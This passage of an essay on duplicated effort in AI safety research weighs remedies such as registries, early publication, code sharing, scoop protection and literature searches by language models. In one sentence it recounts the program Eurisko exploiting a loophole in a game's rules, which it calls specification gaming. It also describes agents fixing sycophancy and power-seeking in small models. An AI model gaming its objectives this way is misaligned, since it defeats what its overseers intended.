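That is far above the 3 to 5% measured in other sciences, but it doesn't show that mathematicians overlook earlier work more often, because the problems are old and well known and people searched hard for earlier solutions once a new one appeared. The AI systems may also have been trained on some of the older work, in which case their results were not independent. The count was possible because each problem has an exact statement and somebody checks for earlier solutions after each result, whereas AI safety has no comparable list of problems.

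### Other signs of health

Authors could lower their field's rediscovery rate without reading more of the earlier work. They could describe each result so narrowly that nothing matches it, or invent new terms so that the screen misses earlier matches. Other measures would help reveal this, though people could game those too.

One measure is how long a field takes to cite earlier work that it first overlooked, since a short delay suggests that mistakes get corrected. But the average delay leaves out work that is never cited. If a field cites four of ten overlooked papers after a year and never cites the other six, its average delay is one year, the same as if it had cited all ten after a year. The share of overlooked papers cited within, say, three years is a better measure. Authors can still easily raise that share by adding long lists of references they haven't read, so the count should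 include only citations that explain how the two results are related.

Citations between communities are easier to count, but the raw share means little. If researchers read even-handedly, a community that produced 10% of the relevant papers would get 10% of the citations. The same 10% would be low for a community that produced half the papers. Authors can also raise the share by repeatedly citing the same few famous outsiders. It rises too when two communities argue, which may be healthy but doesn't mean they are building on each other's work.

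Replication may be the most useful of these signs, because it tests whether results are true. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University read ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite one could be as high as 28%.

The pilot's test also almost guarantees a low score. A paper can rarely cite a replication of its own new result, because replications usually come later. For example, the October 2025 papers on inoculation prompting would fail the test, even though another team has since rerun some of their experiments. A better study would follow each result for two or three years and check whether anyone else tested it.

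Even then, researchers should report the share of results they test separately from the share that pass. Suppose researchers in one field test ten of its 100 main results and nine hold up, while those in another test 60 of 100 and 36 hold up. The first field has a success rate of 90% and the second only 60%, but testing in the second has found 24 results that didn't hold up, compared with one in the first. Researchers who wanted a good score for their field could test its safest results, or rerun the original code and call that a replication. Choosing results at random would prevent the first, and requiring new code or a different model would make the second harder.

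## Which remedies reduce waste, and at what cost?

Researchers repeat each other's work for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help with another. A better literature search might have led Cunningham and colleagues to the 2018 paper on sparse autoencoders, but it couldn't have prevented Anthropic and OpenAI from both refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Other teams continue even though they know rivals are working on the same problem.

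### Older work that nobody looked up

Some medical funders won't pay for a new trial until the applicants have reviewed the old ones. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, for example, expects applicants to cite a systematic review showing that their question is still open. Such a review looks for every relevant study by a stated method. If funders had asked for one after the twelfth aprotinin trial, they would have seen that the drug's effect on transfusions was already clear.

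It is harder to show that the rule works. A funder usually applies it to all applicants at once, so there is no comparison group, and applicants can cite a review without changing their plans.

A funder or training programme could ask applicants for one page that names the closest earlier results, including at least one from another field, and explains how their project differs. If 100 applicants each spend two days on this page, it takes 200 days of work in total, which is recovered if it saves four of them from wasting 50 days each. A full systematic review can take a team a year, which is far too long for a twelve-week project. It would also often have little to combine, since few questions in AI safety have attracted a dozen similar experiments.

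A map of the field would make that page easier to write. Arb Research publishes an annual *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*. For the third, in 2025, its researchers went through every arXiv paper on alignment, every Alignment Forum post and a year of Twitter, and sorted about 800 links by research topic. Many entries list people who work on the topic and link to criticism of it. The entry on inoculation prompting lists both Tan and Azarbal, so a newcomer reading it will learn of both groups that wrote the October 2025 papers.

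The review is deliberately shallow. Its researchers spent about two hours on each entry, were not specialists in most of the topics and used only public information. It is better at showing recent work than older answers from other fields, such as one an economist gave in 1989. Nobody seems to have tested whether its readers duplicate less work, and a popular list of topics could also increase duplication by leading many readers to choose the same ones.

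Even a thorough search can fail if the older work uses different words. In 1981 Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, won a US championship in the game Traveller by exploiting a loophole in the rules. AI safety researchers now call this *specification gaming*, and someone who searches for that term may miss Lenat's account. Surveys such as the one by Barez and colleagues can help by listing old names next to new ones. This is safer than choosing one official term for each idea, which could hide differences between related ideas such as entanglement and superposition.

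Joint workshops have a mixed record. The branches of evolutionary computation came together at conferences, but the 2007 NIPS workshop on adversarial attacks didn't stop deep-learning researchers from repeating older work a few years later. Conferences might do better by assigning one NLP reviewer to each interpretability paper, since that reviewer would have to read it. However, good reviewers are scarce, and some would insist on citations to their own work.

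### Projects that are still under way

A literature search can't find unfinished projects, so some fields keep public lists of them. Since 2005 many leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers didn't register before enrolling patients. The editors mainly wanted to stop researchers from hiding disappointing results, and registries seem to have helped with that. In a 2015 study of large, publicly funded US heart and lung trials, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of the 30 published before 2000 reported a clear benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register what they planned to measure.

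Registries have done less to prevent duplication. In 2020 researchers registered well over a hundred trials of hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19, many of them too small to show whether the drug worked. Anyone could see the overlap in the registries, but nobody had the power to make the teams combine their trials.

A registry for AI safety would also need most teams to take part. If half of all teams use it, both teams in a race will be users in only about a quarter of cases.

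Even with full participation, a registry might save little time. Suppose 200 teams each spend four hours registering their projects and searching for similar ones, a total of 800 hours. If 5% of projects are in two-team races, as in structural biology, then ten projects are in races and five of them are surplus. If two of those five teams stop because of the registry, and each saves 500 hours, the field saves 1,000 hours, for a net gain of 200. That gain disappears if one of the abandoned projects would have caught an error in its rival's result.

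Teams may also fear that an entry will give away their idea. The Protein Data Bank avoids this problem by hiding structures until publication. A registry could hide its entries too, and contact two teams only when their projects match. Whoever ran it would still see everyone's plans, which companies might not allow.

A funder with that knowledge could go further and decide who works on what. Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022) studied a global technology company that changed how it organised the development of its staff's inventions. Centralised development involved less duplication, but each invention was less likely to reach the market. Merton feared this kind of loss when funders try to support fewer projects on the same problem. However, a single company is weak evidence about a research field.

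### Publishing sooner

The best evidence for any remedy comes from a November 2000 change in US patent law that made publication of applications 18 months after filing the default. Applicants who sought protection only in the United States could still ask for secrecy.

In *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (2020), Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues compared patents filed just before and just after the change. They counted how often examiners later cited each patent when objecting that someone else's invention was not new or was too obvious.

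| Comparison | Fall in US objections | Fall in European objections |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed in the month before the change and the month after | 10–13% | 5–10% |
| US and European patents on the same invention | Not available | 7% |
| Patents filed only in the United States and patents also filed abroad | 4–5% | 3–4% |

The last comparison probably underestimates the effect, because the new law also seems to have affected patents filed abroad. Clancy gives the overall range as 5 to 15%, while the paper gives 2.9 to 14.3%. The 14.3% is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale, which the paper converts to 13.3%.

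About 15% of the applicants who could ask for secrecy did so. Lück and colleagues matched these applicants' patents with similar ones from before the change and found no clear fall in objections. This suggests that publication caused the fall for other patents, though applicants who choose secrecy are an unusual group.

Objections may have fallen only because lawyers read the earlier applications and wrote narrower claims, without any reduction in wasted research. But inventors also abandoned fewer blocked applications, so they probably did more than redraft their claims. Research spending didn't fall, which suggests that any effort saved went into other projects.

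Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, found a similar shift after the change. Very similar patents overlapped less, while distant but related patents overlapped more. Inventors seem to have moved away from each other's exact inventions and used more ideas from less closely related work. In an earlier version of the study, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) also reported that companies more exposed to long patent delays raised their research spending by 4%.

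AI safety probably has less to gain from earlier publication, because its researchers already post most finished papers as preprints. The longest delays are now inside companies. Even after the patent reform, about nine-tenths of the objections remained, so most of the overlap must have had causes other than late publication.

### Sharing unfinished work

Researchers could also share partial results while they work. *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports an experiment that tested this with 733 programmers and scientists, who competed for two weeks to write a program for annotating genetic sequences. Boudreau and Lakhani randomly assigned them to three groups. The first kept its code private until the end, the second published every attempt immediately, and the third switched from private to public after a week.

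| | Code private until the end | Code shared at once |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 |
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 100 |

The group that shared its code got the best program with much less work. Its members also reported working fewer hours, 10.0 each compared with 14.1 in the other group. But fewer people took part, and they tried fewer approaches. Both groups tried about 0.6 approaches per participant, so the search may have been narrower mostly because there were fewer participants.

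Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalising from the sharing group's better scores. Only one group worked under each rule, and a single clever entrant whose code everyone copied could account for the result. Half of the sharing group's prize money also went to people whose code the winners had built on, while an AI safety researcher who posts a half-finished idea gets no such payment.

Innovation Growth Lab suggests that researchers should share results early if a problem already has a workable solution, and keep them private until the end if nobody has found one. By that rule, teams improving a known way to detect a model's lies should share early, while teams looking for a new approach to alignment should work separately for longer.

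Researchers may never publish their failed experiments, so other teams may repeat them. If ten teams each have a 20% chance of trying the same dead end this year, and each attempt takes a month, a three-day write-up that everyone reads saves about two months of work. A write-up can also put researchers off a good idea if the experiment was poor, as with the 1954 study of stomach bacteria. It is therefore more useful if the team describes exactly what it tried, so that others can judge whether a different attempt might work.

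Companies have two reasons to keep such results private. A description of an unfixed weakness can help attackers, and a list of failed experiments helps rivals avoid spending money on the same failures. Lück and colleagues compare the second problem to a prisoner's dilemma, since a company that discloses alone mostly helps its rival. Patent law avoided this problem by setting the same default for everyone.

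Companies could share results privately with each other after a delay and leave out details that would help an attacker. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities and threats. The agreement may reduce duplication among the companies, but it won't help a university group that is about to repeat an experiment one of them has already run.

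### Teams that know they are racing

Scoop protection reduces the penalty for publishing second. *PLOS Biology*, for example, won't reject a paper as unoriginal because a rival published the same finding up to six months before the authors submitted theirs. ICLR, a machine learning conference, has a similar rule: reviewers should not penalise authors for failing to compare their work with papers from the last few months.

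These rules help the second team publish, which gives readers a second, independent test of the result, but they don't save any of the time that team spent. They may also reduce the temptation to rush. In another study, Hill and Stein found that structural biologists finished the most competitive projects faster and produced lower-quality structures.

Journals can remove only part of the penalty for being scooped. Scooped teams in structural biology still published most of their papers, but those papers received about a fifth fewer citations than the ones published first. Protecting scooped teams could also attract more people to crowded topics, because being scooped would hurt them less.

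Rules on concurrent work have another drawback if authors take them as permission to ignore a rival's paper. Conferences could require authors to cite any parallel paper they know of, and tell reviewers not to penalize the overlap. The joint release of the inoculation prompting papers gave both groups credit and made the second test easy to find, but it didn't save either group any work.

AI safety can adopt such rules only where it has editors or conference organisers. On a forum, the first post may get most of the attention regardless of the rules.

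### Literature searches by language models

A language model can now do in minutes much of the searching that made literature reviews slow. Sawhney and Sellke's search with GPT-5 found partial progress on ten Erdős problems as well as the ten full solutions. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to the list's "solved" column since October 2025, mostly by finding earlier work. In one case, Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose author had solved problem 1089 without realising it. Someone searching for Erdős's name could easily have missed the remark.

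Models still overlook earlier solutions. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one of them, problem 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Like a result in a forum comment, a solution in an old competition is public, but few researchers would think to look there.

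Automatic novelty checks have the same limitation. *From Solvers to Research* describes PriorProof, a program that looks for a proof's techniques in a dated collection of formal proofs. If it finds no match for a technique, that technique may still exist outside the collection.

AI safety is harder to search than mathematics because its results are rarely stated exactly. A model may have to decide whether a forum post about "deceptive agents" and a paper about trojans make the same claim. In earlier tests, models recognised a match much more reliably than they found one, and their judgements of novelty changed with the wording of the question. Researchers should therefore ask the model for the passage containing the earlier result and read it themselves. Reading an irrelevant paper takes an hour, but a researcher who trusts a false match may abandon an original project.

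No trial seems to have compared teams that use these searches with teams that don't. The Erdős problems show that models can recover forgotten results, but not how much duplicated effort this prevents. A training programme could run such a trial fairly easily by giving a random half of its participants a search before they choose their projects.

### Ideas proposed by AI

Language models can also add to the repetition. Gupta and Pruthi's experts identified 18 of 50 AI-written documents as largely copied, and the source papers' authors confirmed 12 of these. The system that wrote most of the documents had a novelty check, in which a model searched for related papers and compared each proposal with the ten most similar. The check rejected only about 1% of proposals, and the closest copies had passed such checks.

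The system also repeated itself. Researchers in an earlier study used it to generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. Gupta and Pruthi generated 500 per topic and kept 138, so the other 3,500 ideas in the earlier study added only about 60 distinct ones.

These results come from a 2024 model that only wrote proposals. Newer AI agents can also run the experiments, and two studies have examined whether agents doing safety research converge on the same ideas.

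Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's answers as a guide. The agents worked in parallel and shared findings and code. Agents that chose their own starting points soon converged on a few approaches. Giving each agent a different starting direction kept their ideas more varied and produced better results faster.

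In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to fix ten known faults in small language models. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others developed methods and shared their results. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all runs, but for some faults nearly all the methods used the same basic approach. For example, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for reducing power-seeking trained it to prefer some answers to others.

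Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the most influential papers on each fault. A literature review may therefore reduce rediscovery but make researchers, whether people or agents, more likely to choose the same approach.

In this study, however, the convergence didn't clearly hurt results. Runs with more varied ideas did no better, and starting each of five agents from a different human idea didn't help. The two studies may disagree because the ten faults in this one already had promising remedies to improve on, while the agents in the first study had to find a good approach. The studies are not fully independent, since Wen and Kirchner worked on both.

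Chen and colleagues also let agents use a method only if another model judged it novel enough. On a 100-point scale, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. The new methods did at least as well as the old ones on the tests the agents were trying to score well on. In open-ended conversations with the finished models, the new method against power-seeking worked much better than the old one, but the new method against sycophancy worked worse.

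Removing the shared forum lowered the agents' score on sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run. The two runs with nothing removed differ by about six points, as much as the forum's apparent effect, so these results are only suggestive.

Duplicated work by agents costs much less than duplicated work by people. Wen and colleagues spent about $22 per agent-hour. But people still have to decide which of 1,601 methods deserve attention, so near-copies may waste more reader time than agent time.

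### Ranking the remedies

The table puts the remedies in order of how well the evidence shows that they reduce duplication.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main cost | Would it suppress useful redundancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier publication of finished work | A change in patent law, studied in three ways | Companies lose secrecy, and attackers may learn of weaknesses | Only a little |
| Central choice of projects | A reorganisation at one company | Fewer inventions reach users | Yes, more than any other remedy |
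| Sharing unfinished work | One experiment, with one group for each rule | People take part less | Yes, if nobody has a workable approach yet |
| Literature search by language models | Dozens of recovered solutions in mathematics, no controlled trial | Time spent checking matches | Only a little, though it may favour popular approaches |
| Required reviews of earlier work | Clear evidence of the problem, little about the rule | Two days to a year per project | Only if funders also refuse replications |
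| Registries of current projects | Good evidence on honest reporting, weak on duplication | A few hours per project, and exposure of ideas | Yes, if funders use them to reject second teams |
| Maps, shared terms and joint reviewing | Histories of other fields | Regular upkeep and reviewers' time | Only a little, though lists can crowd people together |
| Scoop protection | None, since it isn't meant to reduce duplication | More people may enter crowded races | No, it helps to preserve it |

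A remedy's rank doesn't show whether it is worth adopting. Choosing projects centrally ranks second because a study measured its effect on duplication, but the same study also found its main drawback. Searching with a language model has weaker evidence, but it costs so little that a team could reasonably do it before every project. Combined with a one-page account of the closest earlier work, the search would also address the most common complaint about AI safety, that its researchers don't know what older fields have done.

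Registries are harder to judge because their effect depends on who acts on them. If two teams learn of each other early, they can merge, divide the question or agree to test it in different ways. But a funder who sees both projects in the registry may reject one. AI safety researchers could try a registry used only to put teams in touch, and then count how many change their plans.
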